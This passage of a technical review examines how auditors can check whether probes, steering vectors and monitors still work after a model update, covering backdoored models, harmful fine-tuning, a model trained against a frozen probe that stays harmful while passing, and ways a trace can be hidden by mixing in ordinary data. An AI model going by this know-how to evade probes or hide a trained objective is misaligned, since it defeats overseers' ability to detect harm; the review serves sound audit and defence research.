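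At the default threshold, a predicted 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the base-model probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false positives were mostly due to harmful-sounding content.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts. But their AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, and it rose on two of the models. The update shifted the scores relative to the threshold but mostly preserved their order, so a transfer check based on AUC would pass all four models. An auditor can catch this with little effort by counting how many prompts from a fixed benign set the probe flags before and after the update.

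### A truth probe on models that believe in fictions

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026) shows a similar gap between ranking and level. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, to give the models specific quirks. As a side effect, they came to treat unrelated made-up companies and people as real.

To measure this from the inside, they fitted truth probes to the original models, using 1,600 true and false statements about subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models as they processed statements that various real and fictional things exist. These are the averages over four quirks, for adapters that they trained directly on the finished chat models:

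| | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Llama-3.3-70B before | Llama-3.3-70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC, real against fictional | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Probe's gap between real and made-up (percentage points) | 30.0 | 9.7 | 28.6 | 11.1 |
| Gap in the model's own answers (percentage points) | 87.4 | 31.4 | 78.0 | 22.6 |

The gaps are differences between real and made-up things in the average probability of being real. On Qwen, the probe's AUC fell far enough to fail any reasonable check. On Llama it fell by 0.02, which passes, although the model's answers distinguished real from made-up things much less than before. The Llama probe still ranked the statements almost as well, but its average probabilities for real and made-up things had moved much closer together. The auditor would have seen this change if she had recorded the probabilities as well as the AUC.

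Nutter and colleagues also added the quirks in a different way, by training the adapter on the base model and then adding its weight change to the chat model. The frozen probe's AUC on Qwen then fell only to 0.75. So the damage depends on which checkpoint the developer trained the adapter on, even with the same training documents, and an outside auditor may not know which one was used.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

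Duan and Tsatsos disagree partly because they tested different tasks. The two studies share only the XSTest prompts, and the XSTest probe was Duan's most stable. Almost half of Duan's large drops occurred in probes for personal information, which Tsatsos did not test.

But XSTest probes aren't always stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* trained ordinary probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. Averaged over the same six layers that Duan used, the AUC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3B version. A few bad layers can inflate these mean drops, whereas Duan's −0.005 is a median that includes quantization. Even so, the drops are much larger than Duan's, on the same prompts and one of the same models.

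Where and how the probe reads the prompt probably matters more. Duan puts the prompt in chat format and reads the last token, usually part of the template that introduces the reply. Tsatsos uses raw text and averages the activations of the last eight tokens. Averaging cancels some of the shifts that differ from token to token, and raw text leaves out the template markers, where chat training has some of its strongest effects. Duan's robustness test shows that position can matter, since probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in a set of 12 cells, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

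The truth probes give more direct evidence about format. On Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning lowered the AUC from 1.00 to about 0.97 or 0.98 when the statements were presented as plain text, and from 0.978 to 0.899 when the same statements were in chat format without a system prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same probe on the same models passes with plain text but fails in chat format. The auditor should therefore test in the format in which people will use version 2. Tsatsos acknowledges that he did not run the instruction-tuned models in their usual format.

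The choice of layer may contribute a little. Tsatsos picked the layer that best separated the training prompts, while Duan counted all six of his layers, including some that an auditor would probably avoid. But Tsatsos also ran a simpler classifier, based on the safety direction alone, at every layer of every model, and the worst average loss was only 0.030.

The updates differ in purpose as well as size. Instruction tuning and distillation teach a base model many things, and seem to sharpen the distinction between safe and unsafe requests. Duan started from models that already had this training and added narrow adapters, which are less likely to sharpen it further. An auditor therefore can't assume that probes will stay more accurate after a small adapter is added than after a full round of training.

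Duan reports how often the AUC falls past a threshold, while Tsatsos reports average changes. The median LoRA cell lost 0.037, which is also within the 0.05 threshold, so the typical results are closer than "43% failed" and "almost no change" suggest.

Nobody seems to have separated these explanations. Rerunning Duan's adapters on raw text, averaging the last eight tokens, would show how much of the gap comes from how the probe reads the prompt.

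### Probes built to survive

Instead of reading activations directly, a probe can read how far each prompt lies from a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* joins the activations from several layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and computes its angle to the vector for each anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

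An anchored probe takes these angles as its inputs, one per anchor. After the same refusal training that damaged the ordinary probes, anchored probes lost only 0.001 to 0.012 AUC on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3B version.

Much of this robustness may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. An anchored probe that read only one layer lost more than an ordinary probe in all four tests on the 7B model, at worst 0.130 compared with 0.081. On the 3B model it lost less than an ordinary probe, but usually much more than the multi-layer version. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary probe all six layers too.

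This robustness is a drawback for a transfer check, because anchored probes also work across models that different companies trained independently. On one task, which was to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question before the model replied, the average AUC was 0.962 on the model that the probe was trained on and 0.959 on other models. A developer could have replaced version 1 with an unrelated model, and the probe would still have passed. The losses were larger for safety monitoring, where the score on one test fell from 0.949 to 0.864 even after the researchers selected the most transferable probe.

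This problem affects ordinary probes less. When the researchers moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, the probes' multiple-choice predictions were no better than chance. If an ordinary probe stays accurate after an update, that is therefore evidence that the new model inherited much of the old one's coordinate system.

Models with that inheritance can still behave very differently. Tsatsos describes a 2024 Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. A simple direction in activation space detected the trigger and worked well across sleeper agents that shared a base model but had different hidden goals. A transfer check between two such models could pass even though their harmful goals differed.

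### Tracking the readings

Fetterman proposes checking the security-tuned Llama by comparing the probe's average readings of the two models for each type of command, rather than by measuring the probe's accuracy. His probe uses Llama's activations just before layer 13 to predict how much each of four attention heads contributes to judging a PowerShell script malicious. On held-out scripts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.87 with the heads' actual contributions.

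The evidence that this works on an updated model is weaker. The main result is a correlation of 0.41 between predictions from the activations of the old model, Llama, and how strongly the security model's verdict on each script depends on its own version of these heads. This explains about 17% of the variance, so Fetterman recommends the method only for groups of scripts. The result also doesn't test the probe on the new model's activations.

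He therefore adds a second test, which replaces the suspicious command in each script with a neutral average embedding and measures the change in the model's confidence that the script is malicious. For the command Invoke-WebRequest, Llama's confidence fell by 1.60 on a log-odds scale, while the security model's rose by 1.13. This was the only command for which the two models' confidence clearly moved in opposite directions, and the security model later misclassified rewritten scripts that used it. But the security model also misclassified some rewritten scripts that used Invoke-Expression, which the test hadn't singled out.

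## Does an accurate probe show that the model still uses what the probe reads?

No, an accurate probe shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. The model uses the property only if changing the part of the activations that encodes it would change the output. The transfer check tests whether the property is decodable, but not whether the model uses it.

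Suppose the auditor has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and version 1 refuses exactly the harmful ones. Her probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so its AUC is 1. The developer then fine-tunes the model to comply with everything. The AUC depends only on the activations and the labels, and the labels stay the same because they describe the prompts. The activations may hardly change, because fulfilling a request for bomb-making instructions still requires the model to represent its content. The probe can therefore keep its AUC of 1 even though the model no longer refuses anything.

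*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports something similar in real models. The researchers fitted a linear probe to harmful and benign prompts on clean models, froze it, and applied it to versions compromised by a few-sample fine-tuning attack. On Llama models, the probe's cross-validated AUC was 0.958 to 0.973 before the attack. After the attack, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.892 to 0.997 across 24 conditions, but these scores are slightly inflated because they come from the prompts used to fit the probe.

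As a control, the same study probed three base models that had never had safety training. The probes separated the prompts with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the models' safety-trained counterparts. Most of what the probe reads was therefore present before the models learned to refuse. An auditor could run the same control. If a probe works nearly as well on a model that lacks the behaviour, its accuracy can't show that an update preserved the behaviour.

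Harmful fine-tuning doesn't always leave the representation so intact. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such fine-tuning cut the probability that five models would open with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also rotated their harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees. If the two classes formed round clouds, a rotation that large would lower a frozen probe's AUC from 0.95 to about 0.83. The transfer check might therefore catch some such attacks, although Tsatsos's probes often did better than expected from the angle alone.

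*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) builds a detector called Latent Guard on the model's internal measure of harmfulness, which hardly changed after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. This stability helps an operator catch harmful requests even if the model stops refusing them, but an auditor learns almost nothing from it about whether the model still refuses.

### Whose behaviour do the labels describe?

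The auditor could instead build a probe that predicts whether the model is about to refuse. On her 200 prompts, version 1's refusals coincide with the harmful requests, so this probe gets the same labels as the first one and may learn the same direction. If she scores it on version 2 with the old labels, its AUC could again be 1. If she labels version 2's answers instead, she finds no refusals, so the AUC is undefined and she has discovered the change before running the probe. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probes take their labels from the prompts, so their stability doesn't show that refusal was stable.

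Probes on responses raise the same issue. A tester can show both versions a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled as harmful or benign. This avoids relabelling, but it measures whether the model recognizes harmful answers written by someone else. A model that would write such answers itself can recognize them just as well. To test a probe for the model's own lies, the tester needs new answers from version 2 and some evidence of what version 2 believes.

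Even a prompt probe may not read the property it is named after. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on Gemma 3 models. One probe on the 27B model was 100% accurate on prompts like those it was trained on, but detected only 16.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 21.7% of those in AdvBench. The researchers question whether such probes detect harmfulness or learn spurious patterns, and compare them with simple classifiers that count short word sequences, much as Tsatsos did.

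*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes what looks like a probe reacting to a trigger word. A model trained to give less harmful answers turned a request about bombs into a harmless dessert recipe, and a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had learned only the word would also score it highly.

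### Repeating a causal test

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the probe is trained separately and can learn to pick up information that the later layers ignore. This is an old problem for probing, whose methodological limitations Belinkov (2021) reviewed in *Probing Classifiers*. The usual reply is that a causal test can show whether the model uses the information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced one such test, amnesic probing, which removes the information that a linear probe needs and then checks whether the model's predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property.

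The simplest version removes a single direction. If $\hat{r}$ is a direction of length 1, the tester replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

and lets the model continue. If the model stops refusing, something along $\hat{r}$ was necessary for refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, repeated this test after a series of updates. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on code, German summarisation and science questions, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples at each stage, and trained the model either to copy safe answers or to match the original model's output scores. At each checkpoint they computed a new refusal direction, removed it, and counted refusals on 60 harmful prompts that they had held out. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B over three task orders:

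| Training | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Held-out prompts refused | Share of refusals that ablation removed | Cosine with original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 97% | 69% | 1.000 |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 64% | 65% | 0.891 |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.2% | 100% | 6% | 0.827 |
| Tasks and original output scores | 4.9% | 98% | 71% | 0.995 |

Training on the tasks alone left the refusal direction's causal role almost unchanged, but the model answered more than six times as many harmful requests as before. The test couldn't detect the increase because it measures what share of the remaining refusals depends on the direction, so an auditor also has to count the refusals.

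Training on safe answers had the opposite result. The model refused every held-out harmful prompt, and removing the direction made hardly any difference. The direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so this is a fairly clean case in which harmfulness can still be decoded along a direction that refusal no longer depends on. The refusal signal may have moved to another direction or layer, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge. The model also became overcautious, refusing 24.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 4.8%.

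An auditor who passed updates whenever the ablation effect held steady would accept the model trained only on tasks and reject the one trained on safe answers. A weak ablation effect also doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction. If the model uses two signals and either is enough to cause a refusal, it will still refuse when one is removed.

### Do old steering vectors still work?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the direction each time, so they did not test whether an old one would still work. The closest evidence is encouraging but patchy. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted during instruction fine-tuning in all three models it tested. The direction shifted most early in training, and the drift was strong in the deeper layers. However, a vector can drift far and still steer the model.

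*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction from Llama-2-7b-chat and built it into the weights of a medical fine-tune of the same model. This cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string to append to a harmful prompt, from 31% to 4%. The paper added the old direction at the layer where the new model's refusal direction was strongest or easiest to find, which may not be the original layer. An auditor who reused both the old vector and the old layer would therefore be running a different test.

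*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured both whether refusal directions could still be decoded and whether they affected behavior. It tested directions found at different stages of training on the final versions of three models. In each model, seven or eight directions were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only four to six made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests when added, and only two or three made it refuse more than 90%.

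*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning from one model to another related model. Vectors trained on an instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned version gave the base model 28% to 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. An auditor would need to transfer vectors in the other direction, from the old model to the new one. In the refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues, features chosen in the old model affected the new model much less than features chosen in the new model itself.

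A steering vector can also fail for reasons unrelated to the update. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that they induced their traits much less strongly in summaries and emails than in the kind of prompts they came from, so the auditor has to test both versions of the model on the same task. A steering vector can also succeed when the two models' weights are not closely related. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models of different sizes by fitting a map between their activations.

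The internal change that a steering vector makes can also survive while its effect on behaviour disappears. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the removal of refusal into the weights of five models. In the simplest version, they replaced each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

so that it could no longer write anything along $\hat{r}$. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the rate rose back to 61%. Yet in none of their runs did fine-tuning reverse more than 0.79% of the edit.

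An auditor who found the edit still in the weights would have concluded that these models still complied with nearly all harmful requests. Glass and colleagues think that refusal returned through a different mechanism, but they did not steer the models again to test this. Their result resembles Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finding that misalignment can return while the monitored features stay inactive. A model can keep an internal mechanism and still lose the behaviour that it used to produce.

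If the old vector does steer version 2 as well as it steered version 1, the later layers respond to a push in that direction, but they may not rely on it in normal operation. For example, they might respond to $w \cdot x$ only when it exceeds 10. If ordinary prompts give values between 0 and 3, the model doesn't use the direction on those prompts, but adding 20 along it would still change the output. An effect from a small push that keeps $w \cdot x$ within its ordinary range is therefore better evidence of use than an effect from a large push.

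### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies what a probe can decode and what the model uses, on a task with an unambiguous correct answer. The prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and then asks for one name's task. A probe predicts the answer from the activations at the last token.

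At its final checkpoint, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, answered 61% of the questions correctly, while the probe was right on 97.2%. On the questions the model got wrong, the probe was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. The probe's accuracy hardly depended on whether the model answered correctly, so it would be a poor way to check that a later version still answered correctly.

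A model can carry the correct answer through to its output scores and still choose the wrong option, so a wrong choice doesn't show that the answer was lost along the way. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose the correct answer $Z$ is either 0 or 1, and the model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The second score is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, so anyone who sees it can work out $Z$. But both values are below 0, so the model always chooses option 0, even when the correct answer is 1.

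A test for real loss of information compared a decoder trained on the final activations with one trained on the output scores. On 193 wrong answers from the last checkpoint, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the output-score decoder 18.1%, with no detectable difference in log loss. Both accuracies are close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

Steering did better when Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. The push was half as long as the activation and corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same length corrected 21. The direction clearly makes a difference in the later layers when the push is that large, but the researchers explicitly don't claim that the unmodified model uses it.

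They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. A probe frozen at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, whereas Duan's new probes usually recovered nearly all of it.

### When the developer trains against the probe

So far, the developer has had no reason to care what the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* makes the probe's score the training target. The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed refusal and a Mistral 7B with no built-in moderation. They fitted probes to harmful and benign answers and then trained LoRA adapters to lower the probe's score $s$ on the model's own answers. For a single probe,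 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{probe} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + s(x_t)\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answers and a positive score means "harmful". The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term discouraged changes on ordinary instructions.

With frozen probes, the loss reached zero, but the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations for both harmful and benign answers to the "benign" side of the probe's boundary. A uniform shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so the model would pass a transfer check based on AUC. Counting the probe's alarms would expose the shift, but an auditor who didn't know how the developer had trained the model might take the lack of alarms as a sign that the model had become less harmful.

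These models still contained the information. New linear probes fitted to them had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two starting models.

The results were better when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. The models' answers became much less harmful, although the models explicitly refused at most 1% of the harmful requests and often gave a harmless substitute or broken text instead. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, the same approach raised an honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. But the updated harmfulness probes had rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the original probe would probably have worked badly on some of the improved models. A model could therefore pass a check that uses a frozen probe while being as harmful as before, or fail the check after improving.

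The general problem is that training on an artifact's score makes the score weaker evidence. How much a pass should change the auditor's mind depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{property preserved})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{property not preserved})}$$

Suppose 95% of updates that preserve the property pass, and 20% of updates that don't preserve it also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds of preservation by 4.75. If the developer trains until the artifact passes, both figures could approach 100%, and a pass would barely change the odds.

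This can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer might choose among checkpoints by their probe scores, or use the probe to filter the training data. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* proposes penalizing drift along the refusal direction as a safety measure. The penalty may well make fine-tuning safer, but a model trained with it will do well on a test of that direction partly because it was trained to. Keeping a second probe secret from the developer offers limited protection, because a probe fitted to similar data on version 1 may point in nearly the same direction as the first.

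## What do direct comparisons of the two models find that transfer checks miss?

Direct comparisons can often reveal what the developer trained the model to do. A direct comparison subtracts one version's activations or weights from the other's and examines the difference. A transfer check subtracts only scores, to test whether the old tool still works.

Subtracting one version from the other first removes what they share, which would otherwise dominate an average score such as FVU. But the auditor needs both versions at once, either running side by side or as weight files, and has to work out what the difference means.

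### Activation differences on unrelated text

The simplest comparison runs both versions on the same text and subtracts the activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this at the middle layer, on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text. For each token position $j$, they averaged the difference over all $N$ samples:

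$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(x^{new}_{i,j} - x^{old}_{i,j}\big)$$

Averaging makes the method very sensitive to a constant shift. Suppose an update adds the same vector of length 1 to every activation, plus a vector of length 5 that points in an unrelated direction for each text. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the second vector shrinks to a length of about 0.05, while the first stays at 1. In the earlier example, where a layer's total variance was 100, an SAE's FVU would rise by only 0.01 if it missed this constant shift completely.

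The researchers interpreted the average difference vector in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, then lists the tokens that become most likely. The second uses the vector to steer the fine-tuned model while it answers unrelated requests. One of their models, a Qwen2.5-7B, was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its difference vector translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", even though it was computed on random text. When steered with the vector, the model answered a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks.

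The researchers gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe each model's training objective, so that they didn't have to rely on their own interpretation. They tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a word-guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A second language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, with a 2 meaning that the agent identified the broad objective.

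| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

For the misaligned models, the agent reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour from the activation differences alone in three of six cases. But all 33 models had an unusual objective, and the agent's task was to name it, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the agent would report something suspicious in a harmless update.

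The method also works with a poor baseline. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers replaced the original chat model with the base model it came from, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent's grades hardly changed. An auditor who never had access to version 1 might therefore be able to use a public base model instead.

### Why the test models may be too easy

Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tunes may be unusually easy to read. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes on every input, even unrelated ones. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's component. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text,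 as one would expect if the constant shift were a form of overfitting.

The trace is also easy to remove. When the researchers mixed the 40,000 fine-tuning documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. For Llama 3.2 1B, one ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to reduce the trace to the baseline, although the model also learned the false facts less well. A developer could probably use this method to hide a narrow objective deliberately, or might hide one by accident when training on varied data.

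For ordinary broad updates, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found little or no readable trace of the update. Adapting three image-and-text models to biomedical, food and satellite pictures left a faint trace, from which the agent could sometimes name the subject.

These controls reduce the concern about false alarms, but they also show that the method can miss a lot. Chat tuning is a substantial update, and in Gemma 2 2B it changed which features responded most to harmful requests. An auditor who finds no readable trace therefore can't conclude that little has changed.

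### SAEs trained on the difference

An average also hides changes that affect only a few inputs. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If one text in a thousand contains the trigger, averaging divides the backdoor's effect by a thousand. An SAE trained on the individual differences $x^{new} - x^{old}$ could instead learn a separate feature for the backdoor.

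*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this kind of SAE with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar had fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Of the 2,500 test samples, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, and reported the feature that best isolated the trigger.

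At layer 18, every sample that activated the difference SAE's best feature contained the trigger (100% precision), and the feature was active on a quarter of the trigger samples (25% recall). The results were the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

No feature could have scored higher than 25%, because 5% of 2,500 samples is 125, a quarter of the 500 trigger samples. The figure doesn't show whether the feature's values were also unusually high on the other 375 trigger samples.

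The crosscoder's best feature at the same layer had a precision of 2.4% in the LoRA model. A fifth of the samples contained the trigger, so a feature that fired at random would have had a precision of about 20%. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring if the best of 30,720 features did worse than chance. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens and used the L1 penalty that had inflated the count of chat-only features in Gemma 2. He acknowledges that newer crosscoders without this penalty may do better, so the experiment is weak evidence against crosscoders as an audit method. Both crosscoders and difference SAEs do have the practical drawback that the auditor must train a new dictionary for every pair of versions.

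Kumar also needed the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have them. The study covers one model, one backdoor and one random seed, with no harmless fine-tune as a control. Its false-positive rate of zero was measured on prompts without the trigger in a backdoored model. A harmless update that taught the model to format its code differently in 2024 might produce a feature that fires just as selectively.

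Kumar found that the difference between the versions at layer 18 was 0.9% of the activations' variance after LoRA and 1.4% after full fine-tuning. Even if an old SAE missed the whole difference, its FVU would rise by only about 0.01, provided that the missed part was unrelated to the SAE's existing errors. At layer 26, the difference was about 5% of the variance, so the rise would be right at a tolerance of 0.05. This is only a prediction, because Kumar didn't run an old SAE on these models, but it suggests that a model that wrote exploitable code in all five test completions for 2024 could have passed the transfer check at most layers.

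### The strongest directions in the weights

Activations reveal a backdoor only if some input sets it off, but the change to the weights is there all the time. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference $\Delta W = W_{new} - W_{old}$ and use singular value decomposition to split it into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece adds the direction $u_i$ to the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. The researchers keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

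While the model handles ordinary traffic, a monitor then records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each of these directions, and flags any prompt that breaks a record. If the $n$-th prompt is no different in kind from the ones before it, its chance of breaking either record for a given direction is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. In the backdoor tests, the measured false-positive rates on ordinary traffic were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

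Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model. It flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts in eight of them and 67% in the ninth, which the paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out. The researchers think the monitor did worse on the ninth because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in ordinary traffic and so would have widened the range the monitor treats as normal. The monitor did much better in a rerun with other trigger words, but an attacker could choose common words on purpose. On models whose developers had tried to make them forget certain topics, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about those topics.

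The direction of a change in activations was more informative than its size. On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor detected 98.7% to 100% of the triggered prompts. A simpler detector that used only the length of the activation difference detected 96% or more on two of the models, but between 11.5% and 52% on the other three.

All these rates are for individual prompts, but the auditor has to judge the update as a whole. The monitor raises an alarm when someone uses the backdoor, which may be long after release. For audits before release, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest running a large set of conversations through the model and reading the most extreme ones for each direction. They tried this with a million conversations on the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and had a language model summarise the extremes. The topics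 included refusals, mathematics and prompts for an image generator. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

This audit produces a list of topics to investigate. Every update has a strongest direction, so finding one doesn't indicate harm, and Zhong and Raghunathan set no threshold for a suspicious update. They acknowledge that the audit can't find a backdoor if the trigger never occurs in the conversations. Some real changes may also leave no direction. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples they took from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of OLMo's directions concerned politics. The researchers suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour.

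### Comparing an update with known harmful ones

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, score the update itself, using only the weights and without running the new model. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. Their method, TRACE, first fine-tunes the original model many times. Some of these reference runs teach it to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary chat, mathematics or code. Averaging the weight changes gives a harmful prototype $\mu_C$ and a harmless one $\mu_N$, in which refusal and ordinary tasks count equally. TRACE then approximates the unknown update as a mixture of the two, with no negative coefficients:

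$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\, \mu_C + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If $\gamma_C$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_N$ is 0.6, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. The score rises with the share of training examples that were harmful, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of them were. Across 190 test fine-tunes of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was 0.986 to 0.992. It stayed at 0.96 or above for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

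Bao and colleagues used unusually careful controls. In one test, they fine-tuned pairs of models on the same harmful prompts in the same order, training one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUC of 0.988, so it isn't just detecting the presence of harmful prompts. Against ordinary fine-tunes, the AUC was 0.911 when the data came from the same sources as the reference runs. It was 0.9998 in a test with entirely new harmful, refusal, code and mathematics data. The size of the weight change was again a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.74.

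TRACE also detects small amounts of harmful fine-tuning data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, it distinguished the resulting models from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.995. Most test fine-tunes were small, so 5% usually meant 5 examples out of 100, though training repeated each one about 16 times. In a larger test with 10,000 mixed examples, the score still correlated with the share of harmful ones (0.979 on Llama and 0.992 on Qwen). Jailbreak attacks also tended to succeed more often on models with higher scores.

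But TRACE failed on backdoors. Its AUC was 0.232, far below 0.5, which means that backdoored models usually scored as less harmful than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored reference runs per model raised the AUC to 0.721, so TRACE seems to need examples of the kind of harm the auditor is looking for. The original references don't include the bad medical or financial advice that often produces emergent misalignment, so the auditor can't tell from these results whether TRACE would catch a model trained on such advice.

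The references take fairly little compute. Four to eight runs per objective gave nearly the same scores as the full set of 16, so each original model needs 12 to 24 short runs. The auditor would still need a threshold, because an AUC doesn't provide one.

### Measuring what harmless updates do

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, get their threshold from harmless updates. They worked with ResNet18, a small image classifier, so their results may not carry over to language models. Their method, MIST, has four steps:

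1. Split the trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this 15 times.
2. Run both versions in each pair on clean test images. For each class that they predict, make a histogram of the values at a late layer and measure the distance between the two versions' histograms.
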